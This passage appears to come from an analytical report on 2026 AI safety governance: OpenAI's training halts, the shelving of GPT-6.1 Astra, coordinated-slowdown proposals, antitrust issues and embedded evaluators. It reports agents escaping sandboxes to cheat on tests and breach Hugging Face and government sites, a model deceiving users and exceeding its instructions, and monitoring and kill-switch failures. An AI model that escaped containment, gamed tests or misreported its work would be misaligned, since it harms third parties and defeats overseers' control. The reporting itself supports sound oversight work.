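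## OpenAI's training pauses and shelved model

OpenAI twice halted part of its AI training in the summer and fall of 2026, and in September it shelved a model it had planned to release in October. These are the clearest cases so far of a published safety plan possibly changing what a frontier lab does. OpenAI acted without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime. It is unclear how much credit the plan deserves, because both halts followed incidents in which OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to contain them.

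### The July breach

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of their isolated test environments. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face's, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that they also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding the test answers. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

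OpenAI later wrote that the breach "should never have occurred". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began evading their restrictions in May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious it was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, about a week after the agents first got in.

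OpenAI already had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also quarantined the weights of the research model. Most companies would have done something similar after a serious security breach, even without a safety framework.

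### Astra and the August halt

On 7 August OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra, which had played no part in the breach, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack, the higher of the two in the framework. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

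OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. This kind of training has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. It can make models better agents, but it can also teach them to cheat, and OpenAI found that one of the research model's training runs had reinforced some of the behavior behind the July breach. The company kept its largest planned run on hold after the two weeks ended.

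OpenAI paused only part of its development. It continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work. Some training of Astra also continued under tighter security, while a significant number of other Astra jobs waited to be moved to more secure systems by OpenAI, which moved safety research first. Forlini calls this the first time that OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

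Forlini also writes that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical level. This is broadly right, because the framework called for a halt until the company had set its safeguards for such a model. OpenAI went further by also pausing work on other models, and by acting when it knew only that Astra *might* be Critical. In February, it had been less cautious about whether GPT-5.3-Codex could act autonomously.

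But OpenAI continued some training of Astra under security requirements it had been writing over the previous few weeks. If those requirements were the missing standard, the company complied with its framework, but it did not say in its announcement whether they were. Altman instead appealed to a looser promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That promise depends on what management feels, so it is much harder to break than a rule about a capability threshold.

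OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the company's explanation that models were now approaching or reaching thresholds that dated mostly from 2023. Revising a rule after seeing the first real case is reasonable, though this is also when a company has the strongest motive to weaken it. The changes OpenAI announced in August all made its practice stricter, including monitoring more of its training and introducing safeguards earlier in development. It matters more whether the new version keeps the rule about halting development.

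The Critical finding slowed Astra's release but did not prevent it. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI had begun rolling out the model as GPT-6 Astra a few days earlier, about a month after the finding.

### The September halt

On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot outside OpenAI. The company considered this less serious than the July breach, and its monitoring worked much better. Wu (2026) reports in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and staff began reviewing it three minutes later.

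Staff took longer to stop the agent, ending the run only after two and a half hours. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm. This alert may not have been in the most serious category, or staff may have restricted the agent before they ended the run. There may also have been a technical fault, since the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the "kill switch failed".

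OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its latest models, and stopped running them with tools. It had just disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. The incidents did not appear to have exposed any nonpublic information. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. It did not specify a test that the new safeguards had to pass, so only OpenAI could say when it had met its condition.

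Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. However, Condon puts the decision to halt at about 25 September, so the full halt may have lasted less than a week.

OpenAI used the pause to cut its training environments off from the internet, and then had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of them. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents used its strongest models and found previously unknown ways out, which the company says it closed before training resumed. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that updated versions of Brotli were released after OpenAI disclosed the flaw.

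The framework's thresholds measure a model's capabilities, but a gap in containment triggered the September halt. The halt therefore looks like a management decision, although it fits the framework's general aim. OpenAI may eventually turn such decisions into a rule. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to put the idea into practice.

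### GPT-6.1 Astra

Also on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one of staying within the scope of an authorized task and the other of reporting what it had done.

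These faults mattered more because a user who leaves an agent alone for hours depends on its report of what it did. OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help.

The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for honesty, so it did not clearly require OpenAI to shelve the model. It does call for misalignment safeguards, and bad results on these tests would make those safeguards harder to defend. But management set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. To predict whether OpenAI would shelve another model, an outsider would need to know how strict that standard is and whether it can change.

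OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve the model. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, and one that exceeds its instructions could expose the company to lawsuits. OpenAI had other models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that month, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test of its willingness to hold back a model for safety would be one that customers love and that fails only an evaluation of dangers they never see.

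Still, OpenAI gave up a scheduled release and attributed the decision to alignment tests. Google, Meta and xAI have also delayed models, but reportedly because of performance or infrastructure. Those delays are not evidence of restraint, because a lab with no safety plan would also delay a model that performed badly or that it lacked the equipment to run.

### Verification and cost

Outsiders can see whether a model comes out, but they can't see whether a training run has stopped.

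| Step | Outside confirmation | Known or likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions after the July breach | METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike examined the incident | Delays to research; $4 million to $15 million in computing for the investigation, by outside estimates |
| August halt | None published | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models; a longer delay to the largest run; more computing for monitoring |
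| September halt | None published | At most 11 days of frontier training |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not come out, but the test results are OpenAI's own | The revenue OpenAI expected from the model, and some of what it spent on training |

The public has only OpenAI's word for the extent of both training halts. Gina Neff, a technology researcher, called the August announcement "safety by press release", according to tbreak. The criticism is fair as far as verification goes, though OpenAI published a long and often embarrassing account of the July breach eight days later. It has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which gives many outsiders a chance to contradict it. It is less certain whether the repairs worked. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.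 OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. The outside estimate for the investigation is small, since even $15 million is about 0.002% of OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. The lost time probably cost more. Fortune reported that in early September, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If the September halt covered those agents, even a week would have meant losing a substantial amount of research.

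OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This is an ongoing expense, which CSET calls an installment cost, so it may be better evidence of lasting change than a two-week pause.

The halts may also have benefited OpenAI. It was reportedly preparing to go public, and Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic now seemed to be competing over which was more attentive to safety. Anthropic had said in mid-August that it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, but by early September it had paused some of its training.

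Keeping staff was another consideration. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left OpenAI without the August pause. Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems, had recently left, along with three other senior people who had worked on safety or ethics. Such departures add to the penalty F in the two-lab example.

Neither halt is much evidence about whether a lab can stop alone without falling behind. Anthropic feared losing the lead to less careful rivals, but few rivals could take it in two weeks. OpenAI also kept releasing models throughout September.

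### The plan or the accidents?

Astra provides the best evidence that the plan worked. OpenAI had written down in advance what a Critical model could do and how the company should respond. When early tests suggested that Astra was Critical, OpenAI slowed its release and tightened security, although Astra had not been involved in the breach. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She argued that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay.

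The July breach is strong evidence on the other side. The framework already had a rule about misalignment safeguards for internal use, which The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of ignoring in February. A plan for catastrophic risk should surely cover agents practicing cyberattacks with reduced safeguards, even if, as OpenAI might reply, a test is not a deployment or its narrower reading of the rule was correct. OpenAI also had a monitor it could have used.

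Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the AI safety writer Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the agents had used an improvised message board for months. It adds that many people became far more alarmed about supervision and safety culture at frontier labs as they learned the details.

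OpenAI told reporters that its August measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its announcement it named the breach as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. The Astra finding came less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so outsiders can't tell how strictly it would have applied the framework without the breach. An incident prompted the September halt, and no threshold was involved. The accidents seem to have done more than the plan to make OpenAI stop, though the plan gave it a reason to treat Astra as dangerous before Astra caused an accident.

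David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The halts support that reply, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said in November that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. The halts are weaker evidence about its culture, because one team had seen the warning signs in May, and the people who needed to know about them in July did not understand what they meant. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, but a pause in training is not enough to show that people follow those rules.

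## The calls by lab staff and chief executives to slow down together

OpenAI acted alone when it halted some of its training in August 2026. Three weeks before it announced the halt, more than a thousand people at OpenAI and its competitors had signed a statement about slowing AI development at all the frontier labs together. By mid-September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly backed some version of the idea, although none set a limit on how fast his own company would develop AI.

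### The July statement

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research. They warned that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Industry, government and society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

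The calls did not list the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. To slow frontier AI development, someone would have to measure how fast it was progressing, find out who was running large training jobs, confirm that a lab had stopped one, and decide when it could resume. Outsiders could not confirm even OpenAI's halt in August, although the company had announced it and wanted people to believe it.

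The statement had 1,273 verified signatures two days after it came out, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Some employees of Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral also signed. A week later the total had passed 1,300, and Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement, adding in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) that AI needed mandatory rules.

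Most signers apparently did not want to stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support. Such a modest request could also attract people who disagreed about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down, but someone who thought a slowdown would probably never be necessary could sign the same text to keep the option open.

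The statement achieved this breadth by binding nobody. The signers didn't say what would make them want to slow down, or what they would do if their employers refused. The statement's main value may be in what rival labs learned about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A lab willing to slow down if its rivals did needs some reason to think that they are willing too. Schulman also hoped that labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

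### Shared standards

Also in July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body led by the United States. Such a body could address a weakness in the Seoul commitments, which left each company to choose its own thresholds and judge its own safeguards. American leadership would probably make the body easier to set up, since most frontier labs are American, but harder for China to accept.

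Pachocki made a related proposal in an early September blog post, *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a longer passage, in which he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had established "shared safety bars". He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

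With a shared bar, the same test result would trigger the same response at every lab. Pachocki also expected labs to slow down before they reached an agreement. But he did not propose a particular bar, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that his own company had just released GPT-6 Astra, which people called a "generational leap" toward AGI.

### Amodei's essay

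On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced the post, which had 172 million views by then. Coxon accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed with him that many researchers at the two labs think AI could wipe out humanity, and put the risk of this happening within a decade at more than 10%.

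*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes how Altman responded to that number in an interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief on 11 September. Altman said he did not consider a 10% risk of catastrophe acceptable, and he didn't think OpenAI could push capabilities much further without progress on alignment and monitoring. When the editor asked why he didn't meet with Amodei, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, he replied, "I think that will happen." He had reportedly told his staff that week that OpenAI might coordinate a slowdown with other labs, but that it was unclear whether they would all agree.

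Amodei (2026) published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the next day. He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much from them. He compared studying them to prevent future misalignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

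Two things had changed his mind about the pace of AI development. First, AI was contributing so much to building its successors that progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. Second, in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar motives could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He called on every lab to act as if the breach had happened to it, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

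His plan has three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier lab gives a team of embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company, ongoing access close to an employee's.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

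Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever other labs did. This step makes the company easier to check but doesn't slow it down. The other two steps would slow it down, but they depend on rivals and governments. He also wrote that pacing means only that companies should take adequate time to make models safe and that outsiders should confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

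Amodei would prefer to limit progress through a series of "checkpoints", according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. In his example, a developer whose model could defeat common methods of isolating it would have to get certain alignment properties certified before releasing it. If Heron, the fictional model from earlier, could break out of an ordinary test environment, its developer couldn't release it until those properties were certified. That could take a long time if Pachocki is right that nobody has solved alignment.

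He thinks companies could more easily get around limits on what goes into a model, such as computing power. In the example from Anthropic's policy, where progress is ninefold a year, freezing computing power completely would still leave threefold growth from better algorithms, and perhaps more if AI agents sped up the search for them. But a checkpoint before release also has a gap, because a lab could keep using an uncertified Heron internally to build its next model. Amodei gives this feedback loop as his first reason for slowing down.

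For the third step, he describes four possible agreements with China. He thinks a ban on using AI for biological weapons is feasible, but that having a global body test all models before release would be hard to enforce. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modeled on the Cold War treaties that capped nuclear arsenals, is "just on the edge of possible" in Parekh's summary, and a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

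### What each leader promised

Other chief executives endorsed Amodei's call within hours. Altman wrote that he agreed about the need to pace frontier AI development, called the evaluators "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk endorsed it in three words, then repeated his view that AGI is a greater danger to humanity than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Hassabis also expressed support, though "more cautiously", according to the AI researcher Goertzel (2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*).

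| Leader | What he committed his company to | What he only approved of |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Employee-like access for evaluators, who may publish what they find | Shared limits on the rate of progress; agreements with China |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The same kind of access, with details to follow | Pacing the frontier |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Nothing | Amodei's essay ("Dario is right") |
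| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Nothing reported | Amodei's call to slow down |

Two labs promised to let in outside evaluators. Nobody promised to slow down, though some headlines suggested that the labs had agreed to. The promise about evaluators still has some value because it was unilateral and anyone could later check whether the evaluators had arrived and what they had published.

Two days before the essay, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most labs use for training, had come out against slowing down. He has a financial interest as well, since labs would presumably buy fewer chips if they slowed down.

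### Why wait for the government?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged the labs in September to slow down without waiting for the government. In August, according to Fortune (2026), he had attacked a proposed AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses. He argued that models would wait in long queues for approval while China faced no such constraint.

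His challenge is partly fair. If a lab's leaders believe that developing AI at full speed might kill everyone, it is odd to make their own caution depend on a law. Waiting for one could also take a long time. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) points out that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI.

The labs reply that one company's restraint achieves little if the others carry on, which is also Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. This reply is weakest for whichever lab is ahead, because a leader can slow down for a while without losing first place. Anthropic accepts this point in its policy, where it promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead. Altman can also answer that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August without waiting for anyone, though that is much shorter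 than the year or two that Amodei wants.

Sacks's opposition to a regulator also fits badly with his advice that each lab slow down alone. If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, the two together will probably result in no lab slowing down. To hold both positions, he would have to believe that either the dilemma or the danger isn't real.

### Regulatory capture

Many critics suspected that the leading labs wanted rules that would protect their own position. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration described the companies' attempt to get an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", or building barriers to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse, though they thought safety talks could go ahead if properly structured.

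The suspicion fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Embedded evaluators mainly burden the labs that accept them, because they can expose mistakes the labs would rather keep private. A limit on everyone's rate of progress, like the yearly limit OpenAI suggested in 2023, would make it harder to overtake the leader. Permission for competitors to talk is the easiest to abuse, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to release their products could also discuss prices.

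Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture, and he wants rules to cover every American frontier lab, including his own. The programmer O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, defended the signers he knew as sincere in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He suspected that critics looked for hidden motives partly because it would be frightening to believe the situation was so serious.

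O'Callahan is probably right about most of the signers, since hundreds of researchers at competing companies have little to gain personally from a rule that favors one company. But sincere people can still support a rule that happens to shut out their employer's competitors, so the details of a proposal are a better guide to its effects than its supporters' motives. If a rule exempted small developers and put its heaviest duties on the leading companies, it would be hard to describe it as protecting those companies from competition.

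Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, made a different objection. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied in a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, which a research nonprofit such as METR can't do. Amodei had already called on governments to require other labs to match the evaluator commitment. The main penalty in a voluntary arrangement is bad publicity, so it doesn't answer most of Karpf's objection, but a law that also gave the evaluators' findings consequences would.

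### The share offerings

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. Karpf noted that the company was ahead in the AI race, had made a profit in each of the last two quarters, and was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. He thought Amodei was very concerned about the danger, but not enough to delay the offering.

Some critics see the warnings as advertising, because a product that might take over the internet must be powerful. That seems unlikely to be the main motive, since investors who pay for rapid growth don't usually want to hear that the company should grow more slowly, and the warnings also attracted lawsuits. Other critics think Amodei means what he writes but that shareholders will make it harder for him to act on it. This is a commercial form of the power shift problem described earlier, because a penalty that a private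 company could accept may be harder to accept once millions of people own its stock.

Altman answered that the labs "cannot let egos or incentives for profit or anything else get in the way". Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". No one can check either statement in advance. The offering went ahead on 19 November, raising about $81 billion according to the Associated Press. A listing at least gives outsiders one new source of information, since a public company can face legal penalties for misleading its investors.

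### China

The objection with the most support in Washington was that an American slowdown would let China catch up. Leavy (2026) made this argument in September in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and supported it with a series of posts by President Trump. Sacks had made the same argument against a regulator.

Amodei had anticipated the objection that China could catch up during a slowdown. He accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, so he wants to make that lead as large as possible. He would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and crack down on smuggling, the theft of model weights, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. These measures make the plan more hawkish than its title suggests. Keeping the lead gives American labs time for safety work. If they were nine months ahead, for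 example, they could together delay their work by almost nine months before a Chinese lab drew level.

The second step may get in the way of the third. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. The United States should therefore be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both sides. Export controls could be part of such a threat, but only if the United States is willing to relax them in return for Chinese restraint. If the controls are meant to keep the United States ahead indefinitely, China has little reason to agree to anything. Amodei can justify a short slowdown within the existing lead without resolving this conflict, but he has to resolve it if the danger will last longer than the lead.

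### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Coxon's resignation also raised the question of what other worried employees should do. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, answered in a post called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

The labs' usual argument for staying is the one Anthropic uses to justify its own existence, which is that somebody will build these models, so it is better if careful people do. If everyone who worries about safety left, the remaining staff would do less testing and be less likely to object to a reckless release. The July statement would also have carried less weight if its signers had already quit.

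However, a lab also benefits when these employees stay. They help it build better models, reassure its customers and regulators, and make its safety plan look more credible than the text alone would. Threatening to leave may be more effective than either staying quietly or leaving. Labs compete hard for researchers, and if several hundred said publicly which broken promise would make them resign, breaking it would carry a penalty that management couldn't remove by rewriting a policy. Signing the July statement did not commit anyone to do this.

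### Would an agreement be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab can delay a model on its own for any reason, but a promise to a rival that both will delay may be illegal. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause. Unless the government intervenes, the law may therefore penalize labs for slowing down together, even though racing is what needs to be penalized in the two-lab example.

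A safety motive is not always a defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let companies decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Labs could try to distinguish their case, for instance by showing that a shared safety standard improves their products and leaves them free to compete on everything else. They would find it much harder to defend an agreed limit on how fast the products improve.

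Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold certain conversations about safety. He thought government mediation would help but was not necessary, as long as governments permitted the talks. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

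Altman's and Amodei's positions may be closer than they sound. Labs can probably share research on attacks or agree on how to test a model without much legal risk, and Altman didn't need a waiver for that. Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller thinks labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether such cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker than a new law but would protect the labs less, because it doesn't stop private parties from suing.

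An American waiver would also not apply in Europe, where the same companies sell the same models. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only comparable protection it has since created for agreements between competitors on standards is for sustainability standards.

### Two lawsuits

On 18 September, four subscribers to the labs' products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that the alleged harm falls on people who pay for the products. The subscribers want a court order against the agreement and three times their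 losses in damages. For example, if a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to ten million people for six months, they would lose $60 million and the companies would owe $180 million.

The subscribers do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They rely almost entirely on what executives said in public, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, Altman's response was the acceptance, and Lehane's statement was the confirmation. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. It is normally sensible for a company to ask when it is unsure whether something is legal, but companies may now be more reluctant to ask in public.

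The labs have a fairly good defense in court because they promised one another so little, which will disappoint anyone who hoped the endorsements were real commitments. Altman promised to admit evaluators, but not to improve his products more slowly. Musk only said that Amodei was right. OpenAI kept releasing models throughout September, so subscribers would have trouble showing what they had lost. Lehane's statement is more useful to the subscribers because it refers to actual work between three of the four companies, but joint work on safety need not include an agreement about pace.

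On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued for nearly the opposite reason, asking a San Francisco court to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing their most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. Their suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, and they too quote the companies' leaders, in this case their warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Executives may give fewer such warnings if they expect to see them quoted in court.

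The nonprofits are asking for far more than Amodei proposed, since he rejected a halt to training. But a court order would avoid two of the obstacles he described. It would bind all five companies at once, so none of them would have to stop alone, and obeying it would not require an agreement between competitors. It would not bind Chinese labs, however, and a judge would have to decide which models are too advanced to build, which the labs have not yet agreed on.

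## Outside evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei promised embedded evaluators offices, badges, laptops and ongoing employee-like access at Anthropic, and Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei considered this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable.

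Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model alone can't reveal those procedures.

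Preparing to share records with outside evaluators can help a lab find problems it had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cyber tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that its search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

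### What Anthropic did

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

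Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

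METR was already at work when Amodei made his promise. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's first long assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is far more access than outsiders usually get, but Anthropic has thousands of employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

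Anthropic has therefore quickly done most of what Amodei promised. How long the access will last is less certain, since the company gives it voluntarily.

### What OpenAI did

OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four are credible choices, but the terms are much narrower than Anthropic's.

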